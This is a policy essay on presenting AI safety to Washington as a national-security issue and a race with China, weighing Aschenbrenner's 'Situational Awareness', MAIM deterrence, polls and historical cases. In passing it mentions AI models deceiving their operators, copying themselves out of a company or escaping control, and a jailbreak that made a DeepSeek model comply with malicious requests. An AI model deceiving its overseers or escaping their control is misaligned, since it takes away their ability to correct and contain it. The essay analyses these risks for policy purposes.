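# Presenting AI safety to Washington as a matter of national security and competition with China

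## What it means to present AI safety as a national-security issue

AI safety, in the broad sense common in Washington, is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing grave harm, whether through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. Researchers, think tanks and some AI companies want US lawmakers and officials to act on those dangers, but disagree about how to persuade them. Some use a security framing, which presents AI safety as a national-security matter, sometimes with China as the adversary. They say this gets people who would ignore a warning about the future of humanity to listen and then act. Critics reply that it feeds the race narrative, the claim that the US and China are competing to build the most powerful AI first and that the US must win, and that racing makes AI more dangerous. The dispute intensified on June 4, 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, who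 had worked at OpenAI on controlling AI systems smarter than people, released a book-length essay called "Situational Awareness". According to Lawfare's summary, "Situational Awareness" argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people) could arrive by 2027, and that the first country to reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) would gain a decisive economic and military advantage. Aschenbrenner was also raising an investment fund based on this thesis. He came from the safety field and was telling Washington that safe AI depended on an American lead over China. Some of the people who objected shared most of his forecasts.

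### How an issue becomes a security issue

Aschenbrenner was attempting what scholars of international relations call securitization. This means persuading an audience that something threatens survival, so that measures outside normal politics become acceptable. The classic account, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde's *Security* (1998), breaks the process into parts.

A speaker with some standing picks out something worth protecting, called the "referent object". This is usually a nation, though it can be as small as a person or as large as the human species. The speaker claims that something threatens the object's survival and that time is short, and on those grounds asks for an extraordinary measure, such as secrecy or a suspension of the usual rules. This attempt is called a "securitizing move". It becomes securitization only if the audience accepts it, a condition that *Reconceptualizing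 the Audience in Securitization Theory* traces to the original theory. Who counts as the audience depends on the measure. A secret programme may need acceptance from only a few officials and committee chairs, while conscription needs it from most of a country.

Buzan and his co-authors thought of calling something a security issue as a speech act, an utterance that performs an action rather than reporting a fact, as a promise or a bet does. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* suggests asking anyone who does this: security for whom, from what, and by whom?

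Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" is an example of national securitization, in which the nation (or a bloc it leads) is what must be protected, usually from a rival state. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) identifies the essay's referent object, the thing to be protected, as the "free world", with the United States as its representative and China as the chief threat. The measures Aschenbrenner wanted were extraordinary for a software industry: government vetting of researchers, work in sealed rooms built for classified material, and data centres cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases.

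By contrast, a one-sentence statement published in 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, treats humanity as the referent object and AI itself as the threat, with no country as the villain. Its signatories ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This framing can be called humanity securitization, which scholars class as a form of "macrosecuritization", their term for securitization above the level of the state. The choice between national and humanity securitization matters because, as Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells report, the political scientist Nathan Sears found that great powers tend to let the national version displace the other.

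Securitization theory explains why some issues come to be treated as security matters and others do not, but it can't establish whether a threat is real. A government can go to war over weapons that turn out not to exist, and it can leave a deadly epidemic to an underfunded health department. As Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells stress, successful securitization means that the portrayal of a threat persuaded people. Aschenbrenner was plainly securitizing AI, but showing this does not refute him, and one can't defend him just by saying that Chinese espionage exists. Judging whether the danger is as he describes, and whether his remedy would reduce it, requires other kinds of evidence.

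Mentioning national security does not always amount to calling for emergency powers. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded the language of 25 texts from US government bodies, technical organisations and the press, and separated a "threat" style, which has an enemy and demands exceptional action, from a "risk" style, which is about managing diffuse dangers over time. In the report they examined from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that advised the president and Congress, militarization made up 10.67% of the coded passages and regulation 3.34%. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the figures were 1.60% and 20.32%. That order also cited national security, but it required the developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results, which is roughly what aircraft makers and drug companies already have to do. The researchers chose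 which texts to include, and their counts can show how officials talk but not what effects that talk had.

### Safety and security are different problems

In the narrower sense that engineers use, safety means preventing accidents and loss of control, and security means defending against an adversary. An AI model that deceives its operators is a safety problem, while one that a foreign spy copies is a security problem. English is unusual in having separate words for the two. Chinese uses *ānquán* for both, as the Washington advocacy group Center for AI Policy noted in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025).

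That article responded to the British government's decision in February 2025 to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute's stated focus moved to harms with a clear perpetrator: biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not cover bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, using neither "safety" nor "security" in the new name. The center was to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign adversaries' AI systems.

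The Center for AI Policy did not much mind the British institute's new name, but it worried about the institute's scope. It argued that attending only to misuse is like worrying about who is flying an aeroplane while ignoring whether it is airworthy. An AI system that runs a power grid can fail with no enemy involved. The logic is right, and a security framing can leave out dangers with no perpetrator because they are hard to describe in a vocabulary made for perpetrators. But an agency's name is weak evidence of what it does, and the Center's prediction was too gloomy. The institute kept studying loss of control under its new name and that summer launched a fund for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what their developers intend).

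The two problems also overlap more than the terms for them suggest. A company that suspects its model might try to copy itself to outside computers will want many of the locks, logs and access limits it would use against a disloyal employee. This overlap causes a good deal of confusion in Washington, because people with quite different fears ask for the same security measures.

### Four framings that people run together

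The least contentious security argument is that AI should be protected from theft and misuse. The adversary is anyone who would steal a powerful model or use it for violence, from a criminal gang to a hostile intelligence service. These adversaries may include China, but the argument would hold even if they did not.

The argument about beating China is different because it depends almost entirely on the rivalry with China. In this argument, the danger is that China gets the most powerful AI first, and safety measures are justified because they protect the American lead or use the time that lead provides.

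The best-known advocates of deterrence argue for nearly the opposite of trying to beat China, though people often mistake deterrence for a version of that goal. They are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who headed the data company Scale AI at the time. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), their paper, starts from the fear that any state, including the United States, might make a bid for dominance. Its central idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a name that deliberately echoes the "mutual assured destruction" of the nuclear age.

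On this reasoning, a state with sole command of superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, perhaps even by neutralising their nuclear weapons. Rivals could not rely on the holder's promises to behave. The likeliest route to such a lead is what Hendrycks and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research by themselves and each generation builds a better one. This could turn a lead of a few months into an unassailable one, but it could also end with the builders losing control. A rival such as Russia or China has reason to fear for its survival in both cases, so it will want to stop the project, and it probably can. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point to data centres too large and hot to bury easily, lax security at most AI companies, and chip supply chains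 that a powerful state could block for months or years.

The means of interference escalate from espionage, including the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model; whoever copies them has the model), to cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and then to missile strikes on data centres. If every government knows that its rivals will escalate as far as they must, racing to build superintelligence no longer looks like a way to win. Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reasonably treats the argument as a forecast of how frightened great powers will behave, but Hendrycks and his co-authors also want governments to say in advance what would provoke sabotage, keep their projects visible to one another, and move over time towards inspections.

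The nuclear comparison is misleading in one respect, because nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on sabotaging a project before it succeeds. Critics object that a victim of sabotage might not know whom to punish. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on punishment, because the sabotage has already stopped the project.

Other objections are harder to answer. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation that often advises the US military, observed that a state loses about as much by giving up an AI project as by having a rival destroy it, so the threat gives a determined government little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that such a government would still have to spend heavily on fortifying its data centres, and would reveal its intentions by doing so. That shows the threat could slow such a government down.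 Their further claim, that no state would in practice press on against a robust response, is an untested judgement about how leaders behave. David Abecassis objected that a recursion might finish in days or weeks, before anyone could react; Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections range from months to years. They also say that any race to superintelligence carries the danger of a panicky strike based on bad intelligence, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a policy that relies on sabotage needs good intelligence more than most policies do, because a false alarm would lead to an attack on another country's territory.

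The remaining framing treats uncontrolled AI as a threat to every country, including the one that builds it. It can use the language of humanity securitization but doesn't have to, since American and Chinese generals can each worry about a runaway AI system purely for their own country's sake. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think such parallel self-interest could be a stepping stone to cooperation. They cite biological weapons programmes, which states dismantled for their own security before negotiating the convention that banned the weapons for all. Because this framing can rest on national self-interest, it is compatible with a national-security brief, though it doesn't give officials an enemy to name.

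### One request, pitched four ways

Suppose an advocate asks Congress to require AI companies to protect their model weights much better than they do now. Nearly everyone in this debate supports the request, and it appears to fit all four framings.

| Pitch | The threat | If China catches up | Room for an agreement with China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft and misuse | Criminals, terrorists, rogue states, spies, disloyal staff | Keep guarding the weights; hope that China guards its own | Yes, on keeping models from third parties |
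| Beating China | The Chinese government | Speed up | Little, unless the US dictates terms |
| Deterrence | Any state that bids for dominance | Accept parity; sabotage a dash for superintelligence | Yes, with inspections and a threat behind them |
| Uncontrolled AI | The AI system itself | Get both countries to slow down or share safeguards | Yes, and the pitch depends on one |

Presenting AI safety as competition with China affects how much protection against theft Congress should require of AI companies. Aschenbrenner's chapter *Lock Down the Labs*, in *Situational Awareness*, uses a security scale from Google DeepMind that runs from 0 to 4. By his account, about 1.5 would hold off well-resourced terrorists and cybercriminals, 3 would hold off a state like North Korea, and 4 is the least that would give a company a chance against the most capable states when they make theft a priority.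 DeepMind put itself at 0 in 2024. Someone worried about theft and misuse in general could accept a middle level, but someone who wants to beat China needs 4, which Aschenbrenner thinks companies can't reach without the government.

Hendrycks and colleagues want model weights secured against terrorists and insiders but deliberately not against superpowers. Rivals could not sabotage a project they were unable to penetrate, and a rival that saw such defenses being built might strike before they were finished. Aschenbrenner worries about Chinese spies stealing the weights just before AI begins to improve itself recursively. Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), the deterrence regime Hendrycks and colleagues describe, that theft is one of the milder ways the balance between rivals might hold. An advocate who cites both positions in the same briefing is therefore supporting two different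 pieces of legislation.

If the worry is that the model might escape, as in the fourth pitch, guarding against foreign hackers is only part of what is needed. The bill should also specify what the model can access from inside the company. A company could pass every test of its defences against Beijing and still run an untrustworthy system with wide access to the company's network.

Situational Awareness argues that a lead of one or two years over China would give the United States a reasonable margin to get safety right, while a lead of one or two months would leave no margin and force it to race through anyway. The second pitch therefore helps safety only while the United States stays well ahead. If China catches up, an advocate who has used that pitch to argue for securing model weights has no cautious advice left to give. Parity weakens the other pitches less. A deterrence policy is meant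 to produce something close to rough parity. For someone afraid of uncontrolled AI, a second country at the frontier adds another place where an accident could happen, but this also strengthens the case for talking to that country.

The pitches also differ on agreements with China. Washington and Beijing both have an interest in keeping dangerous models away from terrorists, and neither gains if either loses control of a system. A deal on inspections would fit with deterrence too, though Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary governments would accept one without a way to detect and stop cheating. A deal between equals looks like a loss only in the second pitch, because the United States would give up the lead that makes it safe.

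In practice, hardly anyone keeps these arguments separate. Within a few paragraphs, Aschenbrenner argues for guarding model weights because China would steal them, because terrorists and rogue states would strip out the safeguards, and because isolated data centres are a first line of defence against a rogue superintelligence. Mixing the arguments may do no harm when the request is to guard weights. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use the same case to show that a measure aimed at China can also protect everyone else, by keeping powerful models away from people who would misuse them. But the mixture causes trouble at the next vote, because a senator who backed the bill to stay ahead of Beijing has a reason to oppose a treaty with Beijing that slows both countries down, while one who backed it to stop terrorists does not.

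## The case for the security framing, and how voters and lawmakers respond

The case for presenting AI safety as competition with China depends on three claims. The first is that officials will act on a threat to national security even if they would ignore other AI risks. The second is that an American lead over China would give developers time to make AI safe. The third is that an agreement with China is out of reach, since a treaty that held would provide the same time more easily. Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" ends with a similar position he calls "AGI realism", which holds that superintelligence is a matter of national security, that America must lead, and that the people building it must not botch the job. Readers tend to accept or reject these claims together, but someone might believe that Congress responds only to national security arguments and still doubt that a lead over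 China would make anyone safer.

### How Republican lawmakers took the pitch

In the months before the 2024 election, staff at AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, talked about AI safety with representatives of the House task force on AI, senior congressional staff and think-tank researchers. They described these conversations that November in *Making a conservative case for alignment*. They started the conversations with technical basics, such as how little anyone knows about what goes on inside an AI model. Then they brought up security holes at the leading AI companies and Chinese theft of intellectual property, which they found especially good at conveying urgency. Once the people they met understood the implications, they wrote, many of the proposals came from those people themselves, including more money for the US AI Safety Institute and work with the Pentagon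 on preparing for AGI. AE Studio also found lawmakers receptive to a research programme on AI safety on the scale of the Manhattan Project, especially when it tied the programme to technological supremacy and national security.

This is testimony about the right people, but it is thin. AE Studio gives no count of its meetings and names no lawmaker who went on to sponsor a bill. Nobody received the same briefing with China left out, so there is no telling how much work China did. The company itself gives much of the credit to the messengers, who came across as real conservatives. More than 98% of the alignment researchers and effective altruists it had surveyed that year called themselves something other than conservative, and a Republican staffer may simply have been struck to hear these worries from someone on the same side. (Effective altruists belong to a movement that tries to do the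 most good with limited money and time, and many of them work on AI risk.)

AE Studio also stood to gain, because it urged the government to fund its own kind of research, which it calls "neglected approaches" to alignment. In a footnote, the company admits that it at first felt awkward about lobbying for its own line of work, then took advice to be more direct. It deserves credit for being open about this, but a company looking for research money has an incentive to mistake politeness in a meeting for enthusiasm.

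In its meetings, AE Studio told lawmakers that a conservative approach to alignment did not require slowing down. It thought a Republican government would never tolerate a large "alignment tax", meaning a loss of speed or capability in exchange for safety, and it hoped for techniques that would make AI both safer and more capable. The meetings are therefore some evidence that a security framing can interest lawmakers in funding research. They are very little evidence about whether it could persuade them to adopt a rule that forces a company to stop when a safety test goes badly, because such a rule would be a disadvantage in a race and nobody in the meetings was asking for one.

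### What voters want when staying ahead is free

There is a cleaner test of the message, but it is old and its subjects were members of the public. For GovAI (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe of the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of Oxford University, had the polling company YouGov survey 2,000 American adults. The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund and Good Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, paid for the work.

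Everyone in the experiment read a sentence about an AI arms race beginning between the United States and China. A control group read nothing more. The others each read one further message:

- The US should invest much more to stay ahead of China. A leaked memo by a national security official compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project.
- Racing could lead both countries to deploy military AI that they do not understand or control. Elon Musk warned of a third world war.
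- The same warning about racing, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about managing AI for the good of the world.

Then everyone rated two statements. One was that the US should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the US should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

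The "stay ahead of China" message had almost no effect. In the control group, 49% agreed with investing more in military AI, compared with 48% of those who had read the message. Only the warning with the Musk quotation had a clear effect, lowering agreement with military investment by 27%, according to GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*.

The 27% figure is a relative drop in the average score, a much smaller change than 27 percentage points. Zhang and Dafoe scored answers from −2 for "strongly disagree" to +2 for "strongly agree". The answers listed in GovAI's *Appendix B* imply that the average fell from about 0.61 to about 0.45, or a sixth of a point on a scale that spans four points. The share of people who agreed fell from 49% to 46%, and the share who disagreed rose from 14% to 20%.

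Even this modest effect looks a little fragile, because the identically worded warning that came with the Hawking quotation did not change support for military AI. The weak result for "stay ahead of China" should also be read cautiously. The control group had just read about an arms race too, so the experiment measured what a nationalist argument adds for people who already have the rivalry in mind, as most people in Washington do.

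Mentioning a rival did change opinion in a Gallup survey of 3,128 adults in spring 2025. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that 39% supported developing AI-enabled weapons, but 53% did if another country was working on them. This shift is far larger than any Zhang and Dafoe found, but it is towards building weapons, so it doesn't help those who hope to use the rivalry to argue for caution.

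RAND surveyed 2,000 people in the same spring about leadership in AI itself, funding the work from its own income and philanthropic gifts. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10, and 37% gave it a 10. Ratings of concern about China becoming the leader were almost identical. People who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about Chinese leadership, which RAND took as a sign that the worry is about China in general. It concluded that the public gives "a resounding yes" to the idea of AI as a contest the country must win. The question doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because it didn't ask what people would give up for American leadership, and most people would rate any benefit highly if no trade-off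 were mentioned.

### What voters want when staying ahead has a price

Several pollsters have since asked voters what they would give up to stay ahead of China in AI. In April 2026, Change Research, which named no outside client, asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter rules for AI and keeping ahead of China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reported that a majority chose stricter rules even if that meant potentially ceding the lead. Republicans were less keen than Democrats, though more of them favoured regulation than opposed it. The article gives no percentages for this question, so the size of the majority is unclear.

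Other polls are more mixed. In March 2026, RMG Research asked 1,000 registered voters for Napolitan News Service (2026) whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with little regulation or imposing strict rules that might let a country like China take the lead. Light regulation worried 43% more, strict rules worried 33% more, and about a quarter chose neither. In September, a poll for Politico found Americans split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind, even though 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritize keeping the lead, according to *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026).

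Support for safety rules is much higher when the poll question mentions slower development but not China. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% against. The mention of China probably explains part of the gap between that figure and the even split in Politico's poll, although the questions differ in other ways too. If so, opponents of regulation are right that the China argument helps them, because it takes some support away from safety rules.

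Some of the polls that advocates of caution cite came from groups with a stake in the answer. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for a more careful approach to AI, found that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be first. According to TIME, the institute described the careful option as keeping tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries who could use them against the United States. Respondents were therefore choosing between two national-security arguments, and more of them favored preventing misuse than winning the race. In 2026 the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of musicians, writers and other artists who want protection from AI, commissioned another survey. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports that guardrails were more popular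 than American leadership in technology.

All of this is consistent with RAND's findings. Most Americans want both the lead in AI and safety rules, so poll results depend on whether the question makes them choose. In March 2025, Change Research found that majorities of voters wanted to keep America ahead and slow China down, and that majorities also wanted stricter rules at home even if American companies became less competitive. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, the correlation between supporting military investment and supporting cooperation with China was only −0.05, so a person's view on one barely predicted their view on the other.

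A poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, comes closest to directly comparing how much the public values AI safety and competition with China. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults in the poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

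So the public doesn't seem to need China as a reason to want AI safety. The surveys don't refute the claim about officials, though, because none of them tested lawmakers. A senator gets classified briefings, hears from companies and party leaders, and may well rank safety and the lead over China in the opposite order from constituents. AE Studio's account does cover lawmakers, but it has no comparison group. The pollsters also left out the best argument for the lead, which is that safety depends on it. A voter who believed that would not see a real choice between the two.

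### Whether a lead would buy safety

Aschenbrenner sets out that argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, the chapter of "Situational Awareness" about China. He starts with the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition fought an Iraqi army of about the same size, but the coalition's technology was some 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and the Iraqis tens of thousands. He argues that if superintelligent systems squeezed a century of military research into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's was. He expects China to compete hard, because it builds power stations much faster than the United States and could steal any algorithms it lacks.

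Aschenbrenner wants a long lead because developers might need time for safety work once AI systems start to improve themselves. They might have to stop for, say, six months to make sure they could still control what they had built, or move a large share of their computing power from making AI stronger to making it safe. A country two years ahead could "cash in" six months of its lead and still be eighteen months ahead.

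Aschenbrenner dismisses a safety treaty as "fanciful". He argues that two governments worried enough to sign one would also realise that being months behind could mean being behind for good, so each would be tempted to cheat and would expect the other to. He thinks Cold War arms control was more stable because both sides kept thousands of warheads and would have gained little by secretly building more. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a defence-policy institute, goes further and argues that Beijing wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat while American law holds American companies to the terms. Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal only once the US was clearly going to win. The US would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would give it a share of the benefits, and China would accept limits on the technology.

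Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, took a similar position in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024). He proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, partly by keeping advanced chips from its adversaries, and then offer a share of the benefits to countries that joined it. In *2028* (2026), Anthropic set a target of a 12-to-24-month lead by 2028 and made a safety case for it. If Chinese developers were close behind, Anthropic argues, American companies would feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic supports talking to Chinese experts about safety but thinks such talks go best from a large lead.

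Anthropic also argues that Chinese developers take less care with safety. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. In a US government test, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These findings are good reasons to worry about Chinese models, but they don't show that American companies would use a longer lead to be more careful. Anthropic competes with the companies it wants Washington to hold back, so it would profit from the policy even if the safety argument were wrong.

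A lead over China adds time if it comes from slowing China down, but a lead gained by building faster loses some of that time because dangerous systems arrive sooner. Many of Anthropic's proposals would slow China down by closing gaps in export controls (the US rules that limit sales abroad of advanced chips and the equipment for making them) and by stopping Chinese companies from using fake accounts to collect American models' answers and copy their abilities. In May 2026 Anthropic estimated, with some uncertainty, that the American lead was several months or more, so a six-month pause might have used up all of it.

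A long lead over China makes a pause possible, but someone still has to choose it, and the security argument used to win that lead makes the choice harder. If officials funded the project as a matter of survival, believing that a few months could decide who dominates the world, they will see a six-month pause as giving China six months to catch up.

The Manhattan Project is the usual example. The United States built the atomic bomb largely out of fear that Germany would get one first. In late 1944, an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that the German effort was nowhere near a weapon. Work at Los Alamos continued at full speed, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left for reasons of conscience. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test. The comparison is not exact, because the United States was still at war with Japan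 and had another use for the bomb. But in a rivalry with China, the United States would also have plenty of other reasons to continue.

Aschenbrenner draws the opposite lesson from nuclear history. He says the United States used its lead to build the system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons, and that no other path has been shown to work. The dates don't fit his account well. America had a monopoly on the bomb for four years, until the Soviet test of 1949, but that monopoly didn't produce such a system. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, when five countries had the bomb, and Washington and Moscow had negotiated the text together.

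Even with a lead over China, American companies would still compete with each other. OpenAI could be two years ahead of every Chinese developer and still lose customers to Google by waiting six months. The companies could use the lead to be more cautious only if something made them all wait together, probably a law. Anthropic's paper lists three areas for action: tighter controls on chips, protection against copying, and exports of American AI. It doesn't list domestic safety rules, though Amodei called for some later in the year.

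Events in the autumn of 2026 came close to the situation Aschenbrenner had in mind. American models were ahead, and the heads of several leading AI companies were asking for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Ortutay and Sanders reported that President Trump resisted because he was concerned that China would gain an advantage.

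## The objection that the framing helps to cause the race

Trump's answer was much what critics of the security framing had feared two years earlier, when they warned that an argument for an American lead would turn into an argument against slowing down. They also made the stronger claim that the framing helps to start the race, because a government that calls AI a matter of national survival gives its rival a reason to do the same. Six weeks after "Situational Awareness" came out, Deogin (2024) made this case in *Against Aschenbrenner*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people who work on AI safety debate one another. Aschenbrenner had predicted the securitization of AI, and Deogin thought he was helping to make it happen.

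### The historical argument

The post relies on a doctoral thesis by Nathan Sears, a political scientist at the University of Toronto who died in March 2023, before this debate began. Sears asked why great powers treat some dangers to all of humanity as emergencies but not others. He compared ten cases, three of them in detail. According to Deogin, he found at least partial success in four: the ozone hole, the spread of nuclear weapons, biological weapons, and nuclear winter (the prospect that smoke from burning cities would cool the planet). The other six were the international control of atomic energy, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, global warming, the "climate emergency", biodiversity loss and AI.

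Deogin reports that in each serious failure, humanity securitization, which called for restraint, lost to national securitization, which called for getting ahead. This happened with the atomic bomb in the 1940s. Some of the scientists who had built it wanted international control, but they lost their influence once the national-security establishment took charge of the subject, and fear of losing an arms race outweighed fear of the weapons.

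Deogin reads "Situational Awareness" as national securitization of the same kind. It uses the phrase "national security" 31 times and the word "humanity" 6 times. Of its seven uses of "existential", only one plainly refers to AI's danger to humanity, while three describe a race with China. Aschenbrenner says the theft of model weights worries him most. Word counts are a crude test, and they understate his concern about AI risk, since he devotes a whole chapter to controlling systems smarter than their makers. But the counts match the order of priorities in his "AGI realism", which puts not botching AI development last.

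The claim that the essay could bring about what it predicts rests partly on the cost of AGI. Aschenbrenner expected AGI to be enormously expensive. If his estimate was ten or a hundred times too low, only a government could pay for it, and a government would spend that much only if it thought the nation's survival was at stake. Deogin reasons that if states did not treat AGI as a matter of national security, it would arrive later and they would give up little by pausing, because they had never been keen to spend so much on it.

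Later events have weakened this part of Deogin's argument. Private investors proved willing to pay a great deal, as Leicht (2025) pointed out in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*. When Trump presented Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of private investment in computing for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about civilian risks and benefits. Deogin's argument about perception is stronger. In the late 1950s many American politicians and officials believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, when the United States was. Deogin cites this "missile gap" to show how easily a security establishment can believe it is in a race that isn't happening.

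### Whether the cases show cause

Ten cases are a small sample, and the pattern in them could arise even if the framing had no effect. If a technology promises a large military advantage, officials will discuss it in the language of national security and will also be unwilling to give it up. The military advantage would then explain why the language and the refusal go together. Charlie Harrison raised a version of this doubt in the comments, suggesting that military and economic incentives might matter as much as rhetoric.

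The successes of humanity securitization don't remove the doubt, because it didn't have to overcome a strong national security argument in either case. Damaging the ozone layer had no military use, and chemical companies could make substitutes for the gases responsible. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons served the national interests of the countries that already had them.

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, raised two more problems in his tribute *Nathan Sears* (2023). He wrote that one of the successes looks doubtful, because the Soviet Union cheated on the convention against biological weapons and launched the largest such programme ever. He also suggested that Sears could have counted the control of anti-ballistic missiles as a success. That example is awkward for Deogin, because it evidently shows that national-security reasoning can produce restraint. Washington and Moscow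 agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences while they were still bitter rivals, and each did so largely to keep its own nuclear deterrent working.

The failures also have competing explanations. Deogin says that climate change is hard to securitize because it unfolds slowly and has no simple solution, neither of which has much to do with national rivalry. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, attribute the failures to the structure of international politics, in which policymakers answer to separate states and tend to "eternalize" global threats. Matthew Rendall, a scholar of international relations who builds on Sears, gives a different history of the bomb in *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*. When the weapon was new, people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity. Truman was only half persuaded of the need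 for international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the danger, institutions had grown up around the weapons and getting rid of them had become very difficult.

Deogin also tries to derive the conclusion from a definition. Sears counted a case as a failure when someone with standing called for extraordinary action to protect humanity and states did not respond well enough to reduce the danger. Deogin writes that if national securitization leads to failure in this sense, it is dangerous by definition. That is true, but only evidence about causes could settle whether it does lead to such failure.

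The cases do support the more modest claim that when great powers have seen a technology as decisive in their rivalry, appeals to humanity have usually lost. Someone who encourages them to see AI that way, and hopes they will still be careful, is relying on an outcome that was uncommon in these cases.

### Whether an agreement with China would hold

Stephen Clare replied to the post two days after it appeared. He said that Deogin had treated the matter as a choice between narratives when it depended on incentives, and that Aschenbrenner had considered a treaty and judged it unstable. Deogin admitted missing the paragraph about a treaty, but still thought Aschenbrenner had dismissed the idea without arguing the point properly.

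Deogin's case for a treaty starts from Aschenbrenner's own belief that superintelligence could overcome even a nuclear deterrent. A nuclear power that saw its rival about to gain such an ability would have reason to attack first. The United States could avoid an attack only by finishing before anyone noticed, which is unlikely for a project of such cost and size. If China failed to notice, it wouldn't be racing, and much of the case for hurrying would disappear. If China did notice, both governments would face a race that neither could safely win, and both might prefer to leave the technology alone. This fits defensive realism, the theory that states mainly want to be secure rather than to dominate.

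A deal might also be easier now, while nobody has a superintelligence. The Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, failed partly because the United States already had the bomb and the Soviet Union would not stop building its own until the Americans gave theirs up.

Aschenbrenner and Deogin describe different games. Aschenbrenner's is a prisoner's dilemma, in which cheating is the best move whatever the other side does. In Deogin's, the other side catches a cheat and attacks, so a country does best to hold back if its rival does. Which game governments are in depends largely on how well they can detect a secret project. If a country would gain about as much by breaking out as it would lose by getting caught, cheating is worthwhile only when the chance of getting caught is below a half. If its leaders also fear losing control of what they build,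 breaking out is worth less to them and a smaller chance of getting caught will deter them.

Deogin has the stronger case while AI needs vast data centres, which are fairly easy to detect, but that may change. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect better algorithms eventually to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which inspectors would struggle to find. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless, though they think the risk would rise sharply if one side's AI were visibly improving itself. So Aschenbrenner is probably right that an agreement would not hold for ever. But it would not need to, because a treaty that lasted three years before somebody cheated would give developers more time than the six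 months he hopes to take out of an American lead.

Clare also thought Aschenbrenner far too dismissive of cooperation. But in his last reply he said critics had to show that the security route was more dangerous on balance than attempting cooperation, which might fail or bring its own dangers, such as the spread of the technology or a lasting authoritarian regime. He was right to ask for that comparison, and Deogin's post does not provide it. Seth Herd, who called the post excellent, still thought Aschenbrenner more likely to be right about the best course.

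The same demand applies to Aschenbrenner, because the security route leaves open what America should do after it wins. In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern supposes that an American victory frightens Beijing into a crash programme which produces a Chinese AGI a year later. During that year Washington could sabotage the Chinese programme, threaten air strikes, buy Beijing off with a licence, or simply enjoy the economic growth. Gwern doubts that enthusiasts for the race have chosen any of these or could make a government carry it out. Aschenbrenner's answer was to offer China a deal from a position of strength, but this depends on China accepting terms during the months when it has most reason to panic.

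### A prediction that may fulfil itself

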